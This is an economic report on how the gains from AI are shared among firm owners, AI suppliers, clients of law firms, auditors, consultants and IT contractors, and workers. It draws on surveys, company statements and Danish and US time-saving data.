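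The same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years, with a 1.4 percent rise in productivity, a 0.8 percent rise in output and a 0.7 percent fall in employment. On these figures, about half of the productivity gain would come from higher output and half from lower employment. British firms that planned cuts expected to make about two thirds of them by hiring fewer people. American employees, answering the same questions, thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

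In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US finance executives in late 2025. The table shows the changes the executives expected AI to cause in 2026. Large firms have at least 500 employees.

| Expected effect of AI in 2026 | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Number of employees | −0.7% | +0.1% |
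| Labour cost per worker | −0.3% | −0.4% |
| Other operating costs | −0.3% | +0.1% |

If these answers are accurate, owners would become much richer. Suppose a large firm has sales of 100, a payroll of 30, other costs of 60 and a profit of 10. With the changes in the table, its profit would rise by nearly a quarter, to about 12.3, while its staff would earn slightly less each. A jump that large would be hard to miss in company accounts, so the executives were probably too optimistic or left out the cost of making and delivering the extra sales.

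Revenue is also an imperfect measure of productivity. If AI helps a firm find customers who will pay 1 percent more for the same product, its revenue per employee rises 1 percent even though its staff produce no more. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may include higher markups. This matters because the gains in their survey came mostly from new products and better access to customers, and both can support higher prices.

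A survey of 500 US business leaders by the accounting and consulting firm EY, conducted in September and October 2025, suggests that companies put much of the gain from AI back into the business. According to CFO Dive, among companies that invested in AI, 42 percent had reinvested their productivity gains in new AI capabilities, 41 percent in cybersecurity, 39 percent in research and development, and 38 percent in training staff. Only 17 percent said the gains had led them to cut jobs.

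EY sells advice on AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI pays off and that companies respond by spending more on it. Its respondents were also far more positive than other executives. EY reported that 96 percent of companies investing in AI had seen productivity gains, while in the four-country survey 89 percent of all firms, including at least 84 percent of those using AI, saw no effect. EY surveyed only companies that were investing in AI, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

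Reinvesting the savings from AI only delays the question of who gains. If a company spends them on research, customers may later get a better product and owners a higher profit. If it spends them on more AI, part of the money goes immediately to the AI suppliers.

### Using AI to set prices

AI can also raise profit without making anything cheaper to produce. Suppose a product costs 40 to make, and one customer would pay 100 for it and another 80. If the firm has to charge one price, it does best at 80, which gives it a profit of 80 and lets the first customer pay 20 less than they were willing to. If the firm can use AI to tell the customers apart, it charges them 100 and 80, and its profit rises to 100.

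Customers don't always lose when a firm charges them different prices. If the second customer would pay only 60, the most profitable single price is 100, and that customer buys nothing. With separate prices the firm can serve both. Its profit rises from 60 to 80, and the second customer gets the product, though they may gain little from it at a price of 60.

Companies rarely disclose how they set prices, so economists have looked at their job advertisements instead. In a Kansas City Fed article, researchers counted postings that asked for AI skills and mentioned pricing. Between 2010 and 2024, the share of pricing jobs that involved AI rose more than tenfold, while the share of all jobs that involved pricing fell by more than a third. AI pricing spread even in industries that otherwise used little AI, such as construction and transport.

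In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2025) matched job postings with the accounts of US companies. When the AI share of a company's pricing jobs rose by 1 percentage point, its sales grew by a little over 1 percent over the period studied, its employment by nearly 3 percent and its markup by 0.3 percent. The researchers explain the pattern with a model of a monopolist that doesn't know exactly how much its customers would pay and invests in AI to find out.

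A 0.3 percent rise in the markup is small. It would raise the price of a product that costs 100 to make from 150 to 150.45. Employment grew faster than sales, so sales per worker seem to have fallen. These companies therefore probably became more profitable by charging more relative to cost, rather than by producing more with fewer people. That fits the explanation based on pricing.

The evidence doesn't prove that AI pricing caused the growth. The adopters were already larger in 2010, and an expanding company may hire more people of every kind, including pricing specialists. Job advertisements also miss firms that buy pricing software. A small hotel could use AI to set its room rates without advertising for a data scientist.

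### What adopters pay for AI

Most firms still spend little on AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical small US firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, or $357 per employee, and the typical large one $300,000, or $258 per employee. About 30 percent of the large firms planned to spend more than $1 million. Barrero and colleagues reported an average of $2,068 per employee for 2026, which is several times higher because a minority of firms spend heavily.

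To estimate roughly what share of the gain these bills take, suppose a firm sells $200,000 a year per employee. The 0.29 percent gain that executives in four countries have reported so far would be worth $580 per employee, and the 1.8 percent rise in revenue that US executives expected for 2026 would be worth $3,600.

| Annual AI bill per employee | As a share of the gain so far ($580) | As a share of the gain expected for 2026 ($3,600) |
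|---|---|---|
| $357, typical small firm | 62% | 10% |
| $2,068, average firm | 357% | 57% |

The average AI bill is more than three times as large as the benefit reported so far. Firms are paying now for gains they expect later, as with any other investment. If those gains arrive, the supplier's share falls to about a tenth for the typical small firm and a little over half for the average one. These shares are rough, because the figures come from different surveys and the firms that spend most on AI probably gain more from it. The bills also include staff training and hardware, which AI companies don't necessarily sell, and the extra sales are not all profit.

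Falling prices for AI models should reduce suppliers' share of the value that AI creates, but can still raise their revenue. Suppose a firm pays $1 per task to run 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $3 to it. It gets $3,000 of value and pays $1,000, so the supplier takes a third. If the price falls to 20 cents, the firm also runs another 9,000 tasks worth 40 cents each. It now gets $6,600 of value and pays $2,000. The supplier's revenue has doubled, although its share has fallen to about 30 percent, and the firm's gain has risen from $2,000 to $4,600.

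AI suppliers' revenue has grown, and Anthropic's was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If the company also charged less for the same work, its customers must have bought more than 14 times as much of it. They may also have moved to newer models that cost more per task, so a firm's bill can rise even while the price of a given task falls.

Who gains from a lower AI price depends partly on how firms pay. According to Baslandze and colleagues, small firms spend about two thirds of their AI budget on subscriptions, services and training, and large firms a little over half. If a flat subscription gets cheaper, the owners keep the saving at first because the subscription is a fixed cost. When firms pay by use, a price cut lowers marginal cost at the same time for every firm that uses the supplier, which is close to the industry-wide saving that competition passes on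 most fully. Firms that can easily switch suppliers can also more easily demand the lower price, while a firm that has built its software around one company's model may have to wait until its contract runs out.

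## Do clients of law firms, consultants and IT contractors pay less?

Many clients of IT contractors pay less. Law firms were still raising their hourly rates in 2026, and few of their clients had noticed smaller bills. Some consulting and auditing clients have won discounts, but total spending on technology consultants and average audit fees were still rising in the latest figures.

Law firms, consultants and IT contractors are a clearer test than most of whether clients share in the gains from AI, because they mainly sell their staff's time. Labour is most of the cost of reviewing a contract or testing a program, so a tool that saves hours cuts that cost almost in proportion. Many clients also pay by the hour, so a faster adviser should send a smaller bill without any negotiation. Clients are often large companies whose own lawyers and engineers use similar AI tools, so they have some idea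 of how much time their advisers are saving.

### When a 10-hour task takes 6 hours

Suppose a law firm charges 300 an hour for a task that takes 10 hours, and each hour costs the firm 200 in salary and overheads. AI then cuts the task to 6 hours, and using it for the task costs the firm 40.

| | Before AI | Same hourly rate | Higher hourly rate | Old price as a fixed fee | Lower fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
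| Hours | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hourly rate | 300 | 300 | 400 | – | – |
| Client's bill | 3,000 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Firm's cost | 2,000 | 1,240 | 1,240 | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| Firm's profit | 1,000 | 560 | 1,160 | 1,760 | 1,160 |

The firm saves 760 on the task. If it keeps its hourly rate, the client's bill falls by 1,200, a pass-through rate of about 1.6. The firm's profit on the task falls by 44 percent even though it works much faster, so hourly billing gives it a reason to adopt AI slowly or raise its rate. A rate of about 373 would restore its old profit, and a rate of 500 would leave the client paying as much as before. Both the firm and the client gain at rates between those two.

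Under a fixed fee, by contrast, the firm keeps the whole saving until somebody renegotiates the fee. This gives it a strong incentive to use AI, but the client gains only if it can get the firm to lower its price. The lower fixed fee and the higher hourly rate in the table give both sides exactly the same result, so the client's gain depends on the price they agree on, whichever way the firm bills.

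The table also leaves out the cost of the four freed hours. But lawyers are usually on salaries, so the firm saves that money only if it employs fewer of them or finds them other work. If the four hours go unused and the firm still charges its old hourly rate, it loses 240 on the task. If it sells those hours to another client at 300 an hour, it earns 3,000 from the same ten hours and makes a profit of 960, almost what it made before. A busy firm can therefore give its clients the full benefit at little cost to itself, while a firm short of work has good reason not to.

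### Clients ask for their share

By the start of September 2026, three Wall Street banks were pressing their law firms to share the savings from AI. Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that Goldman Sachs asked firms how much time AI was saving them and expected a share of the savings. Morgan Stanley and Citigroup told firms they intended to introduce new payment arrangements. In extracts published in Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026), Citigroup's global head of legal, Adam Meshel, said that if AI had reduced the hours spent on a matter, the bank expected costs "to come down significantly per transaction".

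Citigroup has started asking firms to bid for work and to explain in their bids how much AI saves them. Morgan Stanley said it would put most of its outside legal work out to competitive bidding by the end of 2026, using fixed fees and other alternatives to hourly billing. The bidding matters more than the fixed fees because it makes firms with similar tools compete, and firms pass on more of their savings when their competitors have the same savings. Neither bank said how large a cut in fees it expected.

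The saving is hard to measure. 9fin, a financial news service, quoted a restructuring partner who sees such requests in almost every pitch, and another senior partner who asked how he was supposed to know how much time he hadn't spent on something. *Storbankerna kräver AI-rabatt av advokatbyråerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that several large US legal departments check with software that flags time entries which don't fit the automation a firm says it has. Clients have also begun to write "AI discounts" into their tenders and into reviews of their panels, the lists of law firms they regularly use.

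*Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports similar complaints from British companies at a London event in November 2026. (GCs are general counsel, the heads of companies' legal departments.) James Kachel of the catering company Compass said that its legal spending on acquisitions had not fallen far enough, although its law firms had invested heavily in AI. Fiona Day, deputy general counsel at Lloyds Banking Group, said the bank now asks firms whether they use AI and what it saves. She also questioned how clients could go on paying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for a fraction of that. These lawyers were pressing for lower bills in future, and none of them reported a price cut.

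### Law firms' rates and profits kept rising

The best evidence on what clients of law firms pay comes from surveys of rates and of the clients themselves. *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt* (Colliander, 2026) brings together several of these surveys. Some come from companies that sell technology to lawyers or legal departments and so have an interest in the results.

| Measure | Result | Who collected it |
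|---|---|---|
| Hourly rates at US firms, 2025 | +7.3% | Thomson Reuters (vendor) and Georgetown Law |
| Profits at US firms, 2025 | +13% | Thomson Reuters (vendor) and Georgetown Law |
| Associates' rates at the largest US firms, 2023–2026 | +33%, to $798 an hour | Persuit (vendor) |
| Partners' rates at the largest US firms, 2023–2026 | +29% | Persuit (vendor) |
| Share of US legal spending billed by the hour | 90% | Thomson Reuters (vendor) and Georgetown Law |
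| In-house lawyers who had seen no noticeable cut in fees or hours | 84% | Juro (vendor) |

A higher rate doesn't always mean a higher bill. If associates' rates have risen by 33 percent, a client pays less for their work only if the hours have fallen by more than 25 percent. In the example with ten hours, they fell by 40 percent, so the client would still have saved a fifth. But associates do much of the research and document review that AI speeds up most, and their rates have risen slightly faster than partners' rates. Firms may be charging more for each hour because they can bill fewer of them, though higher salaries for associates could also explain the pattern.

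The profit figure is weaker evidence than it looks that owners kept the savings from AI. If a firm with sales of 100 and profit of 40 raises its rates by 7.3 percent, sells the same hours and its costs grow by 3.5 percent, its profit rises by 13 percent even with no savings from AI. The figures do show that firms could raise their prices while clients were complaining about them, which suggests that competition between firms was not yet forcing prices down.

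Hourly billing should have passed some of the saving on to clients automatically. Thomson Reuters estimates that AI could free nearly 240 hours a year for each lawyer, or about 12 percent of the hours of a lawyer who bills 2,000. If those hours came off the bill, clients would pay about 6 percent less for the same work, even after a 7.3 percent rise in rates. Yet Juro's survey of just over 130 in-house lawyers in Europe and the United States found that hardly any had noticed their costs fall, and one in ten said their costs had risen. The saving may be smaller than Thomson Reuters estimates, or lawyers may be spending the freed time on more work for the same client. Some may also be working faster without recording fewer hours, which is the suspicion behind the time-checking software.

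Clients find it hard to tell whether law firms are passing on their savings from AI. In Juro's survey, only 7 percent said that their law firms had openly introduced AI tools and reported on them, and nearly four in ten thought firms were using AI without telling them. About 72 percent believed that firms kept all or most of the savings, but they were guessing, since clients mostly can't see firms' costs. Juro sells contract software to in-house legal teams, so it benefits if they become dissatisfied with law firms.

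Fixed fees have not spread far either. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, told the Financial Times that she had not yet seen a general move away from hourly billing. She expected firms to mix fixed fees for routine work with hourly bills for complex work. LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) reports another vendor's survey, by LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools. In it, 94 percent of lawyers said they used AI for legal work and 55 percent expected it to change how firms bill.

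Fee income at the 56 Swedish firms in an annual survey by the business magazine Affärsvärlden rose 5.3 percent in 2025, and the firms expected it to rise another 6.8 percent in 2026. Fee income depends on how much work firms do as well as on what they charge, so the increase is weak evidence about prices, but it shows that AI had not yet reduced clients' total spending.

### When clients do the work themselves

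A client who can't get a lower price may stop buying. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, October 2026) reported that companies' legal teams were increasingly using AI to do work themselves. According to Thomson Reuters, 64 percent of in-house lawyers plan to bring more work in-house. In Juro's survey, just under half of respondents thought AI would let them take over between 11 and 25 percent of the work they now send to law firms, and another fifth thought it would be more than a quarter.

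These are plans and opinions, but if clients act on them, average hourly rates will become a misleading guide to what clients pay law firms. Suppose a company buys 80 hours from junior lawyers at 500 an hour and 20 hours from partners at 1,000. It pays 60,000, an average of 600 an hour. If it takes half of the junior work in-house, the law firm's bill falls by a third to 40,000, but the average rate rises by 11 percent to 667, even though the firm has not changed its prices.

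A shift of this kind could account for part of the average rate at the hundred largest US firms, which passed $1,000 an hour according to Thomson Reuters and Georgetown Law. It can explain less of the rise in associates' rates, because Persuit measures associates and partners separately.

The client doesn't keep the whole 20,000, since it has to pay its own staff and AI supplier. But it no longer pays the law firm's profit on those hours. The threat of taking work in-house also helps clients who never do it, because a law firm can't charge much more for routine work than the client would spend doing it internally.

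### One audit fee fell, but most rose

In the best-documented case, KPMG International, the umbrella organisation for the audit firm's national partnerships, negotiated a lower fee from its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, in 2025. People familiar with the talks said KPMG told Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to replace it unless it cut its fee significantly, according to *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (Irish Times, 2026, first published in the Financial Times).

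Grant Thornton's fee for auditing KPMG International fell 14 percent, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, according to KPMG International's published accounts. The fee was probably set in pounds, so the change in sterling may have been somewhat different. Neither firm confirmed the reason for the cut. KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years, which would justify a lower fee without any AI, so it is unknown how much of the cut was due to AI.

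Audit clients have generally paid more, even as accounting firms spent heavily on AI. A survey published in November 2025 by Ideagen Audit Analytics, which tracks companies' disclosures, found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in every European country it covered except one. Higher salaries, company growth and new rules all push fees up, so AI may have held them down a little without making them fall.

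Academic studies suggest that AI can reduce what clients pay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cites Fedyk and co-authors (2022) and Lai (2025) as evidence linking AI to lower audit fees and smaller audit staffs.

The OECD attributes the effect to better accounting and a smaller gap between what a company and outsiders know about its finances. An auditor who receives cleaner accounts has less to check, so the fee can fall even if the auditor keeps all the savings from its own AI. The study by Fedyk and co-authors also describes AI from before ChatGPT. Neither result is a good guide to how current tools, which can read contracts and draft audit documents, will affect fees.

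Accountants appear to face less pressure than some other professions. A poll in Accounting Today's *AI driving firms, clients to revisit pricing models* found that 35 percent of accounting firms had clients who questioned their pricing because of AI, a slightly smaller share than in the other businesses it covered. A company can't take its statutory audit in-house, because the auditor has to be independent, so its main leverage is to threaten to change auditor, as KPMG did.

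### Consultants: discounts in a growing market

The accounting and consulting firm PwC said in 2025 that it had cut some of its prices because of AI. Its chief AI officer, Dan Priest, told Bloomberg that clients had heard PwC talk about AI and asked for their "fair share of those efficiencies". He estimated that technology consultants had become about 30 percent more efficient at connecting clients' computer systems, and said those gains had largely gone to clients as discounts.

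Priest added that the price cuts had "plateaued" because AI was also improving the quality of PwC's work, and the firm wanted to charge for that. He did not say how large the discounts were, so they could have been anything from a few percent to most of the 30 percent. His statement is still useful evidence that PwC gave discounts, since a firm has little reason to tell future clients about discounts it doesn't give. His account also fits the theory that price competition weakens when firms can persuade buyers that their product has become better or different.

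By the summer of 2026, companies around the world were demanding lower fees or moving work in-house, according to the Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026), from the Financial Times. The drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb pressed its advisers to cut their costs or to replace hourly bills with fixed prices or fees that depend on results. Greg Meyers, its chief digital and technology officer, said he didn't mind if the consultants' margins grew as long as his company also benefited. AI now does much of the security monitoring that the company used to pay outsiders for, and those contracts are ending.

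Spending figures show how uneven the effect is:

| Client or market | Change in spending on consultants | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UniCredit, an Italian bank | −24% | First half of 2026 |
| Société Générale, a French bank | −9% | First half of 2026 |
| Technology consulting worldwide (Source Global's estimate) | +8%, to $420 billion | 2026 |

The banks' figures combine lower prices with fewer projects, and neither separates the effect of AI from ordinary cost-cutting. The worldwide figure includes $140 billion of advice on new technology, much of it about AI. Companies may therefore pay less for each piece of old work and spend the saving on new work from the same consultants. The remaining spending includes $236 billion for installing and connecting systems, the work that AI threatens most.

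SAP, whose software many large companies run on, claims that changes to its products will help cut the cost of outside consultants by up to 50 percent. Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, laughed when asked about this but agreed that AI had reduced the cost of installing SAP's systems. He said his firm would need three or four times as many people if it still worked as it did 20 years ago. Prices for existing services have fallen before in this industry, which has so far grown by finding new work.

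However, clients have become less loyal. In Source Global's survey, 55 percent of clients said they would use the Big Four more in the next 12 months, down from 80 percent a year earlier. Capgemini's shares had lost 31 percent of their value in 2026 and Accenture's 27 percent, which suggests that investors expect the firms to pass much of the savings on to clients or lose the work.

### IT contractors have cut their prices

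The clearest evidence that clients pay less comes from India's IT companies, which write, test and maintain software for firms all over the world. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026), a Reuters report from August, quotes the chief executive of Persistent Systems as saying that clients wanted the same work done faster and for 25 to 30 percent less. If AI cut his company's costs by 30 percent, as Priest's estimate for systems integration might suggest, the clients would be asking for nearly all of the saving.

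Contractors rarely disclose how much they concede to clients, and accounts of what they do disclose differ. TCS, India's largest IT company, has given a figure of 10 to 15 percent. Share.Market, a broker's website, reports that TCS passes on project-level productivity gains of 10 to 15 percent when a contract comes up for renewal. Wright Research, an investment adviser, reports that TCS passes on 10 to 15 percent *of the saving* when it signs a contract and usually recovers the money by taking on extra work in the same negotiation. If AI saves 12 on a contract worth 100, the client gets 12 by Share.Market's account and less than 2 by Wright Research's.

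Infosys told investors that productivity gains "will get passed back to the client largely", according to Share.Market. Wipro said it has to promise future gains to win large AI deals, so it gives up that margin before it has made the savings. HFS Research, an analyst firm, says Infosys and TCS are passing on a measured share of the gains, while Cognizant and Tech Mahindra are redesigning their pricing to keep more.

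In *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, said that AI could disrupt about 40 percent of the IT services industry's work, and that revenue from this work could fall by 3 to 5 percent a year for a few years. He expected another 55 percent to grow by about 10 percent a year with AI's help, and the remaining 5 percent, work that exists only because of AI, to grow by 30 percent. On those figures the industry would still grow by 5 to 6 percent a year. Clients as a group would therefore spend more, even as the price of older services fell.

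HCLTech's own guidance was more modest. It expected revenue to grow by 1 to 4 percent in the year to March 2027, and later raised the bottom of that range to 2.5 percent. It put the revenue loss from AI at 2 to 3 percent a year for its own mix of services. That figure includes both lower prices and work that clients have stopped buying, so the price cut on any one contract could be much larger or smaller.

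If owners were keeping the savings, profit margins should be rising, but the two companies' results for the year to March 2026 point in different directions:

| | TCS | HCLTech |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth, with exchange rates held constant | −2.4% | +3.9% |
| Operating margin, before severance or restructuring costs | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| Change in that margin | +0.7 points | −0.4 points |

TCS's higher profit margin may partly reflect a weaker rupee rather than gains from AI, because the company earns much of its income abroad and pays many of its staff in rupees. In TCS's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief said the weaker rupee had added 1.1 points to the margin in the last quarter alone, before the company spent that gain on staff, partnerships and marketing. Revenue rose by 4.6 percent in rupees but fell by 2.4 percent at constant exchange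 rates. Better prices also added 0.4 points to the margin that quarter, which is hard to reconcile with heavy discounting across the whole business.

Contractors and clients have also changed how they divide the saving. Reuters reports that Cognizant and Daimler Truck agreed in February 2026 to split the savings from AI. Under a June 2025 deal, the German utility E.ON pays HCLTech nothing for the first year and then an amount that depends on efficiency gains and business results. Both accounts come from unnamed people who knew the terms. TCS says that about 80 percent of its contracts for running clients' finance, personnel and similar departments now tie its fee to results. Such a contract gives the supplier a reason to use AI and gives the client a share of the gain without another negotiation, though the two sides must agree on how to measure it.

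Some suppliers may be promising more than they can deliver. Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, said that rivals were guaranteeing prices on the assumption that productivity would rise by 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years. That is 8 to 12 percent a year, and rising chip prices could make AI more expensive over the same period. If the gains fall short, clients will keep their low prices and the suppliers' owners will pay the difference. Infosys said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense, so there is a limit to how far clients can push prices down.

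Long contracts delay price cuts, but some IT clients are starting to reopen them early. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reported in September that some clients were asking for cuts of 25 to 30 percent, and others for more work at the same price. An analyst at the research firm Gartner said this was becoming more common but was not yet widespread, and was happening mostly at large companies that could measure the gains. Contracts that charge by headcount or hours are the most exposed to these demands, because the client can see on the invoice when three engineers do the work of five.

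IT clients have done better than law firms' clients, probably mostly because IT contractors face more competition. Many firms can test software, and AI has removed part of the advantage that large contractors had from their huge workforces. In the quarter to June 2026, revenue grew by 16 percent at Persistent and by about a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms, but by only 1 to 3 percent at the four largest that Reuters compared. A company that is defending a takeover or a billion-dollar lawsuit has fewer firms it trusts, and the fee is small compared with what it could lose, so it has little reason to switch lawyers over price.

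The adjustment has hurt some of the industry's staff. TCS laid off more than 12,000 people in 2025, and a former finance chief of Infosys told Reuters that the big contractors would no longer need large numbers of entry-level engineers. TCS announced pay rises from April 2026 for eligible staff at all grades. Those who stayed may therefore have shared in the gain, but annual rises were normal in the industry before AI.

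### Why firms say the bill should not follow the hours

Firms that resist discounts first cite the cost of AI. KPMG International, which had pressed its own auditor over AI savings, said developing and running AI systems can add costs. Goodwin's *Law Firms Seek Bespoke Differences in Legal AI* (2026) says the US law firm will spend about $25 million a year buying and building AI. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports 9.7 percent growth in law firms' technology spending and a 37.2 percent rise since 2021 in their investment in knowledge management, the systems that store and reuse past work.

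These sums are small compared with the rates. If a firm with 1,000 lawyers, each billing 1,700 hours a year, spent $25 million on AI, that would come to about $15 per billed hour, or 2 percent of an associate's rate of $798. Much of this spending is a fixed cost, which in theory shouldn't affect the price a firm charges in the short run. The argument is stronger for smaller firms, which have fewer hours over which to spread the cost, and for IT contractors, whose agents can run up large computing bills on a single project.

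Liability is a better argument, because a law firm remains responsible for advice that AI helped to write, and the risk doesn't shrink when the work takes less time. Suppose each task in the earlier example carries a 1 percent chance of a claim for 50,000, an expected cost of 500. If the bill falls from 3,000 to 1,800, that cost goes from being a sixth of the bill to more than a quarter. Clients may value the firm's liability less than firms assume. In Juro's survey, 44 percent of in-house lawyers said they would be comfortable handling the legal risk themselves even if they halved their spending on outside lawyers.

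Firms also argue that AI makes their work better and that clients should pay for that. KPMG expects better quality to be AI's most powerful effect on audits, and Grant Thornton said that its fees reflect expert judgement as well as technology. Clients can hardly judge whether an audit would have caught a fraud had there been one, whereas they can tell whether a computer system works. Auditors' claims about quality are therefore hard to disprove, which gives them more room than IT contractors to keep their fees up.

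The last reply is that firms should charge for the value of their advice instead of by the hour. Sean Fitzpatrick, chief executive of LexisNexis, has predicted that AI could push the price of the most expert legal advice to $10,000 an hour. His company sells AI tools to lawyers, but his reasoning is sound, if incomplete. If AI does the first nine hours of a ten-hour job, the remaining hour may be when a partner decides whether a merger is legal, and that decision is worth as much to the client as before. Kachel agreed that there would always be a market for judgement, but he and the other general counsel were objecting to paying for the other nine hours.

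## Where does the time that AI saves at work go?

Workers spend most of the time AI saves them on other work. In Denmark, which has the most detailed data so far, 85 percent of the chatbot users who saved time used it for other tasks. Their pay and recorded hours did not measurably change.

### What Danish workers did with the time

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) matches workers' survey answers about AI with official records of their jobs. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, the researchers and Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to take the survey, and about 25,000 completed it each time. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can clearly save time, including accountants, teachers, software developers and office clerks. The records show each person's monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024, so the researchers could follow the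 same people from before ChatGPT's release until two years after it.

About three quarters of those who had used a chatbot at work said it saved them time. The researchers estimated the hours saved by combining how often people used chatbots with how much time they saved on a day of use. They counted any saving between 15 and 60 minutes as 37.5 minutes. With eight-hour days, that is about 8 percent of working hours for a daily user and 1.6 percent for someone who used a chatbot once a week. The average saving was 3 percent of working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

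The survey then asked people who had saved time what they did with it. They could choose more than one answer.

| | Marketing | Software developers | Teachers | All 11 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, as a share of working hours | 6.1% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Did other tasks | 86% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Spent longer on the same tasks | 34% | 37% | 15% | 29% |
| Took more breaks | 9% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
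| Had more leisure | 8% | 8% | 4% | 6% |

Marketing staff saved nearly nine times as much time as teachers did, yet they were no more likely to take extra breaks and only slightly more likely to have extra leisure.

AI also created some of the work that filled the time it saved. About 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots where employers encouraged their use, provided them or trained staff to use them, compared with 8 percent where employers did nothing to promote them. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking what AI had produced or making sure its use followed the rules, and another quarter involved fitting AI into how the workplace operates.

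Some of this work fell on people who didn't use AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had added to their workload, mostly because they had to watch for and respond to students' use of AI. A student who saves an hour on an essay may create extra work for the teacher, but a survey of AI users would include only the time the student saved.

### How much of it reached their pay

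Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users in the same occupations, by about 9 percent if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent if not. But the gap existed before ChatGPT came out, because better-paid people were more likely to take up the tools. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay since November 2022, they found no difference between users and non-users, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for hours and hourly wages, and the earnings result held even for people who used chatbots every day or saved more than an hour a day.

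The 2 percent limit shows that users didn't receive the whole 3 percent saving as higher pay or shorter recorded hours. But they could have received half of it, because an effect of 1.5 percent could go undetected. Official records may also miss small amounts of free time, since a salaried clerk who leaves half an hour early on Fridays probably still has a full week on record. However, few people in the survey said they had gained leisure.

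In the 2025 draft of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard asked people how much AI had changed their earnings and compared the answers with the time they had saved. Only 3 to 7 percent of the saving showed up as pay. For someone earning 60,000 a year, saving 3 percent of working time is worth 1,800, and between 54 and 126 of that would reach their pay. The main text of the 2026 version no longer gives this share, and the researchers advised caution about it from the start because the official pay records weren't precise enough to confirm it. The claim that little of the saving reached pay is much firmer than the exact percentage. In the 2026 version, 97.7 percent of users said that AI had not affected their earnings.

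Rigid pay is not an obvious explanation for the lack of an effect on earnings. Most Danish workers negotiate their pay with their employers every year, and firms can hire and fire cheaply. Neither teachers, whose pay unions negotiate centrally, nor software developers, who negotiate individually, saw an effect, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise than the average. Workers may accept the same pay for easier or more interesting work, or they may overestimate how much time they save. Employers that haven't endorsed chatbots may also be reluctant to reward people for using them.

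Employers didn't use the saved time to cut staff either. Total hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, and an effect larger than 2 percent is again unlikely.

Chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation since 2022, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI may have helped them do jobs they had little experience in. But people often change occupation for better pay, and the comparison is with all other workers rather than with others who also changed, so it is unclear how much of the 12 points is due to AI.

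*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) studied whole occupations and had more encouraging results. Earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to AI, while unemployment barely changed. The Danish comparison could miss such a rise if users and non-users both got it, but 99.5 percent of the non-users said AI had not affected their pay. Exposed occupations also differ from others in many ways, as the studies of industry prices showed, so their pay may have risen for other reasons.

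### How much time are Americans saving?

The Danish data end in 2024, and AI tools have improved a great deal since. The longest-running estimates come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of US workers aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Respondents who used generative AI for work in the past week estimate how many more hours they would have needed without it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, users saved an average of 5.4 percent of their hours in November 2024, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

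Across all workers, including those who don't use AI, the time saved by AI rose from 1.4 percent of work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. These figures come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database.

Almost all of this growth seems to come from more people using AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing 2.2 percent by 39.2 percent gives an average saving of about 5.5 percent per user, almost the same as in November 2024.

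That is odd, given how much more AI can now do. Part of the reason may be that the survey's highest option is "more than 4 hours", so a programmer whose saving grew from 5 hours a week to 20 would give the same answer both times. New users may also save less time than early enthusiasts, which would hold the average down even if every existing user saved more.

The total is still small because workers in the same survey used AI during only 6.3 percent of their working hours. If that work would have taken 8.5 percent of their hours without AI, the tools cut the time spent on it by about a quarter.

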